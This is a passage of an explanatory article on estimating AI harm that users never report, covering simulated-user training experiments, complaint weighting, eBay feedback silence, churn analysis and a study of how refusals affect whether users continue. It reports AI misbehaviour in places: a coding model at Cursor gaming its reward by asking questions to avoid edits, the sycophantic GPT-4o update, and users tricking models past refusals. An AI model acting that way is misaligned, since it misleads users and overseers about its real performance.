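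Kongsilp does not know why. These models may have had too few good lessons, since they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models trained on the true outcome. But runs with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp lists as a next step a run limited to two correct lessons a day, which would help settle the question.

A developer who ignores ambiguous reactions faces the same trade-off. Ignoring them avoids training the model on failures that users responded to politely, but it also discards the data from most successes. The developer still learns nothing about people who gave no feedback.

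### Customers who thanked the agent for failures

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and the third reader judged how each conversation ended.

The reader understood the customers correctly, but the customers were often wrong about whether the agent had done what they asked. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. Of the conversations that became lessons, 80% were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent.

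Over 30 days, the exam task completion rate of the larger of two models (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks, which it practised every day, its rate fell from 25% to 2%. Models of the same size that learned from true outcomes rose to 35% on the airline tasks.

The larger models' scores across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 13% even when they were trained on true outcomes. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed most often. Their scores fell much more on telephone support than on retail, where the drop was small enough to be chance. These results are tentative because there were only three runs of each kind and none without training. They suggest that a model trained on its successes could get better at what it already does well and worse at the rest, even if every user reported accurately.

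### What simulated users cannot show

Kongsilp chose how often the WebShop users would give up, complain or stay silent. Real people may differ from them in how polite they are and how often they give clear verdicts. The third reader also had an unusual advantage, because its instructions included an example almost identical to a give-up that the second reader had misread.

More importantly for silent exit, the simulated users never stop using the product. The model received 30 tasks every day, no matter how badly it had done the day before. The experiments show what can happen when feedback is misread during training, but they cannot show who would leave or whether losing them would make a model worse. The results also come from very small models, and a larger one may be better at judging its own work.

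### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that people can attach to Meta AI messages. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers during training, to predict whether a message would get a heart. They labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not, so a message that satisfied someone who never uses emojis got the same label as one that made someone leave.

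Hearts were most common in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI. People also used them to end a conversation warmly. Someone checking a benefits rule would probably have had little influence on what the reward model learned.

The researchers then trained two chatbots, giving this reward more weight in one than in the other, and compared them with a third that did not use it. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. Both chatbots scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, and too much weight on hearts led the chatbot to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

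People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, so hearts are a plausible sign of satisfaction among people who use them. But this does not show that training a model to get more hearts would make people who don't use them more likely to stay.

At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues found that their coding model exploited another gap in the feedback. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In a separate live comparison, an updated model received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. This could mean that users were happier or that more of them gave up without writing. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, which supports the first explanation.

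### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the GPT-4o update it had withdrawn in April was also trained with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, several reward signals scored the model's answers, and high-scoring kinds of answer became more likely. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

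OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. We therefore can't tell from its account how sycophantic the ratings alone would have made the model.

The tests before launch gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trial generally looked good. The expert testers did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The user trial did not measure it in enough detail.

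The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring early use, including user feedback. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, therefore also helped expose it.

This case shows the limits of ratings but does not demonstrate silent exit. OpenAI did not report that people harmed by the update had left without complaining, or that their absence had skewed the ratings. The known problem was that people approved of answers that could be bad for them. In that respect, the case is closer to the customers who thanked an agent for failing than to the retention loop.

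OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, provided they stay long enough to report it. In May, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It planned to let some users who wanted to give direct feedback try new models early, but such volunteers are probably among the least likely to leave without complaining.

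## Estimating hidden harm from the complaints that arrive

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users rate it and 90% of those ratings are positive. Then 1.8% of all users have said they are satisfied, and 0.2% have said they are not. The other 98% could all be satisfied or all be dissatisfied, so the satisfied share of all users is between 1.8% and 99.8%.

Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. They are calculated the same way as the earlier range for five-star ratings, except that each user is now either satisfied or not. The gap between the two bounds equals the share of users who stayed silent, as Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

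A range that wide is hard to act on. Manski recounts that three statisticians proposed a similarly cautious treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, and that one of them, William Cochran, later played it down because the possible errors were too large for the results to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should report the wide range anyway, then show how far each added assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but make it less credible.

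### Assumptions that narrow the range

| Assumption about the silent users | Satisfied share of all users |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 99.8% |
| No more satisfied than the raters | 1.8% to 90% |
| Within 20 percentage points of the raters | 70.4% to 99.8% |
| Both of these | 70.4% to 90% |
| Exactly as satisfied as the raters | 90% |

A company that reports "90% of users are satisfied" is making the assumption in the last row, perhaps without realising it. As Molinari (2020) notes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, the available data cannot refute this assumption, because only the missing ratings could do so.

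*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses an assumption like the one in the third row, that the average among unobserved people lies within some distance K of the observed average. Choosing K is difficult. A researcher who picks people at random can calculate how likely a gap of any given size is, but she can't do this when users decide for themselves whether to rate.

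Knowing that some of the silence is unrelated to satisfaction also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) examines HIV data from Malawi in which some test results were missing because of careless data collection, which was unrelated to whether the person had HIV. Suppose a software bug hid the chatbot's rating button from a random half of users. Then 4% of those who could rate did so, and the range becomes 3.6% to 99.6%. This is barely narrower, because most people who saw the button ignored it.

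Manski also describes combining the ranges for groups that should have the same true rate. In one example, the survival rate could be 40–70% among one doctor's patients, 20–60% among another's and 50–100% among a third's. If all three rates are really equal, they must lie between 50% and 60%. But a developer who assumed that the benefits assistant's groups A and B had equal rates would rule out the difference they needed to find.

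The 102 complaints about the assistant prove only that it harmed at least 102 of its 100,000 users. The plausible range therefore runs from 102 to 100,000, a factor of nearly 1,000. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, advise analysts to give no estimate when the range spans more than a factor of 100.

Trends in complaints may be more reliable than totals. If people remain equally likely to complain, twice as many complaints mean twice as much harm, even if nobody knows how much harm there was to begin with. But that likelihood can change suddenly, as it did when the FTC simplified its fraud form.

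### Dividing by complaint propensity

A developer that knows how readily each group complains can estimate the total. The method is called inverse-propensity weighting, and *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces it to a 1952 paper on surveys by Horvitz and Thompson. If 5% of harmed users complain, each complaint stands for 20 harmed users, and if 1% do, each stands for 100:

harmed users = sum over groups of (complaints ÷ complaint propensity)

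For the benefits assistant, this gives 90/0.05 + 12/0.01 = 1,800 + 1,200 = 3,000, which is correct. The result depends heavily on group B's propensity:

| Propensity assumed for group B | Harmed users in B | Total harmed | B's harm rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,400 | 4,200 | 12 times |
| 1% (true value) | 1,200 | 3,000 | 6 times |
| 2% | 600 | 2,400 | 3 times |
| 5% (same as group A) | 240 | 2,040 | 1.2 times |

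A rough estimate of the propensity can still be useful. A developer who knew only that group B's was between 0.5% and 2% could not tell whether the assistant had harmed 2,400 people or 4,200, but would know that group B's harm rate was at least three times group A's. That is enough reason to look at what the assistant tells people in their second language.

Weighting also magnifies chance variation. If group B sent 9 complaints in one period and 15 in the next, its estimate would jump from 900 harmed users to 1,500, even if the assistant hadn't changed. Weighting magnifies mistaken complaints too. If one in every 2,000 unharmed users also complained, the developer would receive about 48 more complaints, and the weighted estimate would rise by about 1,300 harmed users.

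A larger sample does not fix wrong propensities. *Demystifying Double Robustness* reports simulations in which the error in some weighted estimates grew with sample size.

### When only a limit on the propensities is known

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer can use reports to compare harm between groups if it can put an upper bound on how much more readily one group reports harm than another. The method divides a group's share of reports by its share of the population. If that ratio is 1.75, and the group's members send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as people in general, then they suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. Using reports of vaccine side effects and data on mortgage decisions, Dai and colleagues identified groups already known to fare worse, with a fraction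 of the data that researchers had originally used to find them.

This works best for groups that complain a lot. Group B makes up 10% of the assistant's users and sends 11.8% of its complaints, a ratio of 1.18. With the same limit of 1.25, the developer could conclude only that group B's harm rate is at least 0.94 times the average, when the true rate is four times the average. To detect the problem, the developer would need evidence that harmed users in group B complain less than average. If it could show that they send at most half as many complaints each as the average harmed user, the minimum would rise to 2.35 times the average.

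### Where the propensities can come from

Complaints alone can't show what share of harmed people complained. Raval calculated his weights from lists of fraud victims, but few companies have such a list. Usage logs can help predict who gives feedback, but only from differences the logs record.

Another source is a random sample of users. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) gives the calculation for ratings:

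P(rates, if dissatisfied) = P(dissatisfied, if rates) × P(rates) ÷ P(dissatisfied)

The first two terms on the right come from the ratings, and the last comes from the random sample. Suppose a sample shows that 30% of the chatbot's users are dissatisfied. Since 2% of users rate and 10% of ratings are negative, a dissatisfied user has a 0.1 × 0.02/0.3 = 0.67% chance of rating. For a satisfied user, the chance is 0.9 × 0.02/0.7 = 2.6%.

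By then the developer has already learned from the sample how many users are dissatisfied. The propensities are mainly useful for interpreting later ratings, until somebody takes another sample.

The sample has to include harm that people don't know about. Suppose half of group B's 1,200 harmed users don't know the assistant misled them. If the developer surveyed people about their problems, it would find only the other 600, who sent all 12 complaints, and would estimate the propensity to complain at 2%. It would then estimate 2,400 harmed users in total instead of 3,000.

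A developer could also borrow propensities to complain from a similar product, but this risks stretching the evidence too far, which Manski calls "wishful extrapolation". Raval found that differences between areas were steadier than overall rates, so borrowing only the ratio between groups may be safer. If the assistant's developer knew that group B complains one fifth as readily as group A, it could count each of B's 12 complaints five times. That gives 60 for group B and 90 for group A, which correctly puts group B's share of the harm at 40% but doesn't reveal the total.

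### Groups that send no complaints

Suppose the assistant also had 500 users who wrote in a third language, and it harmed 60 of them. With a complaint propensity of 1%, there would be a 55% chance that none of them complained. If none did, the weighted estimate would be 0/0.01 = 0, and dividing by a different propensity would still give 0. Even if the developer knew that the propensity was 1%, it could not rule out a great deal of harm, because the chance of receiving no complaints falls below 5% only when about 300 of the 500 users have been harmed.

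If these users cannot complain, perhaps because the form is only in English, their propensity to complain is zero and we cannot divide by it. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) deals with the general problem of outcomes that have no chance of being observed. Without further assumptions, we can say only that the number of harmed users is between 0 and 500.

### Counting silence on eBay

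Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, studied the feedback that eBay buyers leave about sellers and found that silence was informative. eBay showed each seller's "percent positive", the share of feedback that was positive. The median was 100%, and a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth.

These scores did not reflect many bad purchases. Buyers left negative feedback on only 0.39% of more than 44 million US transactions in October 2011, but they opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, even though a dispute takes much more effort.

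Buyers had reasons to keep quiet. Feedback was not anonymous, and until 2008 sellers could retaliate with negative feedback of their own. Some sellers harassed buyers to make them change a bad rating, and one sued. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* points out that, in Hirschman's terms, eBay wanted buyers to speak up ("voice") but pushed them towards leaving ("exit").

Nosko and Tadelis therefore created a score called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive feedback by all of the seller's transactions, including those where the buyer left no feedback. In their example, two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so both are 99% positive. The first made 120 sales, so 20 buyers were silent and the effective score is 82.5%. The second made 150 sales, so 50 buyers were silent and the score is 66%. Buyers could not calculate this score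 because eBay did not show them a seller's total number of transactions.

The researchers then followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011. People who bought from a seller in the top quarter by effective score were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy again on eBay within 180 days than those who bought from a seller in the bottom quarter, after adjusting for price, type of product, the buyer's experience and other factors. The effect was much larger for people making their first few purchases than for those who had made hundreds. The displayed score was a poor guide to whether buyers would come back. Those who chose sellers with a perfect record were slightly less likely to buy again, perhaps because wary people chose those sellers.

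### The search-ranking experiment

Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search results to test whether better sellers caused people to come back. From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, 10% of US traffic saw results that ranked sellers with high effective scores nearer the top. eBay assigned the rankings by browser rather than by person, so the researchers analysed only users whose searches all came from one browser. Their sample included about 1.26 million people who saw the new ranking and 11.5 million who saw the old one.

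The average effective score of the sellers people bought from rose only slightly, from 61.57% to 62.27%. People were just as likely to buy something during the experiment, so the new ranking did not seem to make products harder to find. The share who bought again within 180 days was 61.85% with the new ranking and 61.55% with the old one. After adjusting for earlier purchases and search activity, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 1,300 people. It was still statistically significant, and about as large as expected from the study of new members, given how little the sellers changed.

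The experiment is good evidence that silence contained information about quality, although the new ranking also changed which products people saw. It does not show how many silent buyers were unhappy. The sellers' average effective score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of sales went badly.

The score would be harder to use for a chatbot, because users rate few of its answers. About 65% of eBay buyers left feedback, so a seller with many silent buyers stood out. People also rate some subjects more than others, as they did with Meta's heart emojis, so a low share of positive ratings for benefits advice might reflect the subject rather than the quality of the answers. A fairer test would compare two versions of a chatbot, randomly assigned to users who ask about the same things.

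Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay to use the score in its rankings without publishing it, because buyers might not know how to interpret it and sellers would probably start harassing people who left no feedback. A chatbot team whose bonus depended on such a score might ask for ratings only after conversations that seemed to go well.

### Estimating reporting rates from repeated reports

Cities face a similar problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that the number of reported incidents alone can't separate the two. Their solution uses the second, third and later reports of the same incident:

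1. Start a clock when the first report arrives. This report shows that the incident exists, but nobody needs to know when it began.
2. Stop the clock when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed limit, such as 100 days.
3. Count the reports that arrive while the clock is running, leaving out the first.
4. Add these up over many similar incidents and divide by the total time on the clocks.

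The result is the reporting rate, λ. The method assumes that people report an incident independently and at a steady average rate. The average wait from the start of an incident to its first report is then 1/λ, the same as the average wait from one report to the next.

Suppose a city counts further reports of three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after each tree is first reported, and receives two, zero and one. The rate is 3/60 = 0.05 reports a day, so the average delay before a first report is 20 days. If trees like these lie for 30 days before somebody clears them, the share that nobody ever reports is e to the power −0.05 × 30, or 22%, which means about 22 trees go unreported for every 78 that residents report.

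The count has to exclude the first report because every recorded incident has one, even in places where people rarely report anything. The observation period also can't end at the second report, because the count would then always be zero.

Liu and colleagues' statistical model accounted for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the neighbourhood. It also accounted for incidents that could attract only one report, such as a request to prune a particular tree. These made up about 66% of incidents in their main model.

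### Results from New York and Chicago

The New York data covered 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. Liu and colleagues estimated that a typical hazardous tree was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Comparing smaller areas, they found reporting rates about three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

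Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, but these associations were modest. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. Areas with higher reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, so a city that used incident counts to judge residents' willingness to report could easily have been misled.

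Chicago's data contained 949,352 requests about things like potholes, street lights and water. Reporting rates again varied widely between areas, and people were quickest to report open fire hydrants. Liu and colleagues call the results largely consistent with New York's, and areas with more Black residents had somewhat lower reporting rates in both cities. But income and education had the opposite association in Chicago, where an increase of one standard deviation in either went with about 5% slower reporting. A developer should therefore be careful about borrowing weights even from a similar service in another place.

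Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, provided a good test of the method because the researchers knew roughly when the trees had fallen. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays matched closely (a correlation of 0.88). For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method can show that one kind of incident has a longer average delay than another, but it predicts the delay for a particular tree poorly.

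*Scaling the Queue* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues but applies their idea backwards. It sets the share of reports that are duplicates equal to one minus the reporting propensity, so a neighbourhood that sends four reports of every incident has a propensity of 25%, while one that sends a single report of each has a propensity of 100%. In Liu and colleagues' method, more repeat reports over the same time mean a higher reporting rate.

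### Do AI failures recur in a form that allows this?

Liu and colleagues say their method suits public problems that many people encounter separately, and they suggest also using it for software bugs. It doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most bad chatbot answers are private in this sense, because only one person sees them. In the invented deployment, each harmed user complains at most once, so each piece of bad advice produces at most one report.

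However, the fault behind the advice may affect many people, for example if the assistant tells everyone who asks that part-time earnings don't count. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also affected many users, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes individual users' feedback as essential to the update's withdrawal. A developer could record when the first complaint about such a fault arrived and count further complaints until the fault was fixed.

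But somebody would have to recognise that differently worded complaints concerned the same fault. The complaints might not be independent either, since one popular Reddit post can prompt hundreds of others, which would make the reporting rate look too high. The number of complaints a day also depends on how many people encounter the fault, so group A might send more than group B only because it has nine times as many members.

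Unlike a city, a developer that knows about a fault can search its stored conversations for everyone who received the same wrong answer, if it has kept them and may use them for this. Suppose it finds 400 people in group A and 200 in group B, of whom 20 and 2 complained. This gives direct estimates of the two groups' complaint rates, 5% and 1%, which the developer could use to weight complaints about similar faults. But it can search only after someone reports the fault or it finds the fault some other way, and a fault that affects only group B may go unreported for a long time.

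## Churn analysis: what departures can reveal

People who leave without complaining still leave a trace, because the log records when they last used the product. Churn analysis looks for patterns in those departures that might point to unreported harm. A developer has to:

1. Decide what counts as leaving.
2. Estimate how the risk of leaving changes over time.
3. Compare users who met a suspected fault with similar users who did not.
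4. Read the conversations that people had just before they left.

### Deciding who has left

*A Survey on Churn Analysis* (2020) distinguishes products with a contract from products without one. A subscriber leaves by cancelling or not renewing. In a 2017 contest to predict churn at the music service KKBox, a subscriber counted as having left if she bought no new subscription within 30 days after the old one expired (*Exploring Cumulative Effects in Survival Data Using Deep Learning Networks*, 2025). Someone with a free account has nothing to cancel, so the company must decide how long she can be inactive before it counts her as gone.

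Churn analysis needs a cut-off, the length of absence after which a user counts as having left. A longer cut-off makes it more certain that an absent user has really left, but it also means discarding more data, because a 30-day cut-off can't be applied to someone whose last visit came 20 days before the log ends. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) used a 10-day cut-off for three months of logs from a Taiwanese bank's chatbot, because about four fifths of returning users came back within that time. Among users who had been away for more than 10 days before the end of June, 94.5% did not return in the remaining month or more of data.

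The right inactivity cut-off for counting a user as lost depends on what people use the product for. A person may consult a benefits assistant only when her job or rent changes, so a 10-day cut-off would count many satisfied users as lost.

A developer can also count dropped tasks, which Park and colleagues treat as a sign of dissatisfaction with Alexa. This signal arrives within minutes instead of weeks, but a person who drops one task may return the next day.

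### Estimating the risk of leaving

When the data end, some users are still active, and nobody knows when they will leave. Statisticians call these records right-censored. The usual way to handle them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention* (2025) applies to online shoppers:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all departure times up to t

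S(t) is the estimated chance that a user stays longer than time t. At each departure time, d is the number of users who leave and n is the number still under observation just before.

Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and 100 leave in the first week. Of the other 900, 300 joined so recently that their records end after one week. Of the 600 still observed in the second week, 60 leave. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of staying beyond two weeks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so an estimated 19% leave. Counting the 300 recent users as if they had stayed would give 16%, and dropping them would give 23%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the recent users would have left at the same rate as the other 600, which could be wrong if, say, most of them had just arrived through an advertisement.

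The end of a record is easy to mistake for a departure. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used chat histories donated by students, and each history ended when the student donated it. A student who kept using ChatGPT every day would look as if she had left, so the researchers warn that their results describe the donated records and do not predict when students will stop using ChatGPT.

In the online-shopping data, customers were most likely to leave early on. An analysis can easily miss these early leavers. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests and how long they kept returning. They excluded anyone with three or fewer sessions because they wanted to see habits form. That suits their question, but a developer looking for silent exits would need those people most.

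Seasons and product changes can also produce misleading patterns. A homework chatbot will lose users when term ends, however good its answers are. If a fault appeared in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would make it seem to have caused departures that were due to the holidays. Comparing users who encountered the fault with users who didn't in the same week avoids this problem.

People may also move between products from the same company. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 and, from October 2023, GPT-4 separately. Anyone who counted only GPT-3.5 conversations would have recorded a departure each time a user switched to the better model. Zhu and colleagues could follow these moves because they grouped conversations by anonymised IP address, but someone whose address changed would still look like one user leaving and another arriving.

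### Errors before people gave up on a banking chatbot

The banking study is an early attempt to link departures to particular failures. It covered 1,685 people who used the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Li and colleagues looked for exchanges in which the chatbot misunderstood a relevant request or failed to recognise it. This happened in 25% of the exchanges where people typed their own words and 0.4% of those where they pressed a button.

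Of the departures that followed such errors, 45% came after a single error, 75% after no more than two in a row, and 90% after no more than three. The first error accounts for so many departures mainly because more people met one error than met several. Only 14.9% of users left at their first error, compared with 25.9% at a second consecutive one. The departure rate fell sharply after four errors in a row, probably because the people still trying by then were unusually persistent.

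The messages before a departure gave some clues about what had gone wrong. When someone added to an earlier message and the chatbot said it didn't understand, more than half the time they left and did not return within 10 days. Before leaving, people had also more often reworded their request than changed the subject, although changing the subject was the more common response to errors overall. *Predicting and Exploring Abandonment Signals in a Banking Task-Oriented Chatbot Service*, a later study, trained a model to predict abandonment from conversations. The model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its predicted departures that were real with the share of real departures it caught.

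Neither result shows how many people left because of an error. Users in the bank's full dataset averaged 1.7 sessions, so many would probably have stopped after one or two visits even if everything had worked. They could also use the bank's website, its app or a branch, so people who gave up on the chatbot may have remained customers. Measuring the effect of the errors would require comparing these users with similar people who encountered none.

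Finding similar users to compare is difficult. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users who varied their wording more in their first sessions kept using the service for longer. Experimenting may have helped them get more out of it, or they may have been more interested from the start. People who ask hard questions are also more likely to get wrong answers, and they may be more or less likely to leave for reasons unrelated to those answers.

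### Refusals as a natural experiment

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way to make a fairer comparison when a chatbot refuses a user's request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an identical request in another. In one set of logs, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon plot involving hypnosis. The model refused nine times and wrote the plot once. Because chance helped decide who got a refusal, researchers can use existing logs almost like a randomized experiment.

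A deliberate experiment would be hard to justify because it would mean answering some risky requests that the model would otherwise have refused. Companies that build products on another firm's model also usually cannot adjust its refusals.

The study covers 15 models and 354,127 English conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. For each conversation, Kireyev recorded three things:

- T is 1 if the model's first answer was a refusal and 0 if it was not. Language models made these judgments.
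- Y is 1 if the user sent another message after that answer and 0 if not.
- X describes the user's first message. It consists of 1,024 numbers that represent the meaning of the text, plus a score for how risky an automated safety filter considered it.

The analysis uses only messages with a risk score above 0.01, since models rarely refuse the rest. The quantity it estimates is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

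where Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. The condition T = 1 limits the average to conversations in which the model did refuse. So τ is the change that refusals made to the share of those users who sent another message. Nobody can observe Y(0) for them, because they never got an answer, and it has to be estimated from users who did.

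### Matching and doubly robust estimation

The matching method pairs each refused message with a similar one that the model answered, then compares how often the two groups of users continued. The result depends on what counts as similar. When Kireyev matched only on the risk score, a request for Python code to destroy the world was paired with an exam question about a facial nerve. A stricter version also required the messages to have similar meanings, which produced more sensible pairs but fewer of them.

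The study's main results come from doubly robust estimation, which uses all the conversations. One model predicts m₀, the chance that a user with a given message would continue after an answer. Another predicts e, the chance that the chatbot would refuse that message. The estimate is then

τ = (1 / number of refusals) × [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m₀) − sum over answered conversations of e/(1 − e) × (Y − m₀)]

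The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. The second corrects the model's errors using answered conversations, where users' actual behavior after an answer is known. It gives the most weight to messages the chatbot was likely to refuse, because those most resemble the refused ones.

The hypnosis request shows how this works. In one of the nine refused conversations, the user did not continue, although the model estimated a 29.3% chance that she would have after an answer. That conversation adds 0 − 0.293 = −0.293 to the total. The user who got the plot did not continue either. For that conversation m₀ was 0.371 and e was 0.497, so it adds −(0.497/0.503) × (0 − 0.371) = +0.367. This offsets part of the apparent loss, because the model had overestimated how likely people were to continue after an answer. Adding the contributions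 of all 36,410 conversations in this set and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either m₀ or e is right. But it still assumes that nothing outside X affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues.

### Results for 15 models

Kireyev ran the analysis 19 times, once for each model on each set of conversations, and 13 of the runs gave reasonably precise estimates. Seven of these show a statistically significant loss, and the other six show no statistically significant effect.

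| Model and conversations | Change in share who continue, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
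| GPT-4o-mini, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, no chat training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

"General" means an ordinary sample of WildChat traffic, and "risky" means a sample chosen for its higher risk scores. The Vicuna, Koala and Llama conversations come from LMSYS.

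One of the larger effects was for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, where a refusal cut the share of users who continued from about 27% to 14%. Adjusting the analysis to compare similar messages made a large difference for some models. Koala users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but most of that gap disappeared after the adjustment. People who send risky requests often stop after one answer whatever the model does.

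The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample. A company therefore can't assume that a published figure for its model applies to its own customers.

### How far to trust the estimates

A factor missing from X could still bias the results. For example, a certain writing style might make a model more likely to refuse and also be more common among people who give up easily. For six of the 13 estimates, the result in at least one of the matched comparisons would hold unless a hidden factor more than tripled the odds of a refusal. The other estimates are easier to overturn or harder to test.

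Adding the date to X, to check another possible source of bias, moved the estimates by at most 0.13 points in the three largest sets, even though GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Labelling errors mattered more. When a different model labelled the refusals, six of the seven losses remained significant, but Vicuna-13b's shrank to 1.8 points and could have been chance. This check did not account for people who appeared in many conversations, so its results may look more certain than they are.

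The method needs a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky messages. Its refusals were often so predictable that there were few answers to compare them with, and its estimate was too imprecise to include. The strictest chatbots may therefore be the hardest to study this way.

### A missing message is not a lost user

Kireyev measures whether someone sends the next message in a conversation, and says that ending a conversation is different from closing an account or never coming back. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt twice in a month, and continued the conversation when it answered but abandoned it when it refused. The abandoned conversation counts as a loss, but the user may have opened a new chat to try again.

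Sending another message does not show that the user is happy, either. Of the non-empty messages that people sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. Only 8% complained without trying again. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo set, 41% of all messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to provide. The apparent gain of 8.2 points seems to reflect these persistent users.

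A person who leaves after a refusal may not have been harmed. The refusal may have done some good if she wanted help threatening a neighbour, but it may have left her worse off if she wanted to know whether two medicines were safe together. The estimate counts both departures the same way.

Kireyev suggests using the same design for other features of an answer that vary by chance, such as its length or how much it hedges. A developer might try it with factual errors, by comparing people who asked the benefits assistant the same question and happened to get right or wrong advice. Unlike a refusal, though, a wrong answer often isn't obvious. If people can't tell the wrong advice from the right advice, they will be equally likely to send another message after either, and the method will show no effect however much harm the wrong advice does later.

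### Leaving because the answer was good

Search engines faced a similar problem long before chatbots did. If a person searches for tomorrow's weather and the results page shows it, she has no reason to click on anything. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) called this good abandonment. The researchers sampled Google searches that people in the United States, Japan and China had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They judged that an ideal results page might have answered between 19% of these searches (on computers in Japan) and 55% (on phones in the United States). These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers guessed from the search terms alone what people wanted.

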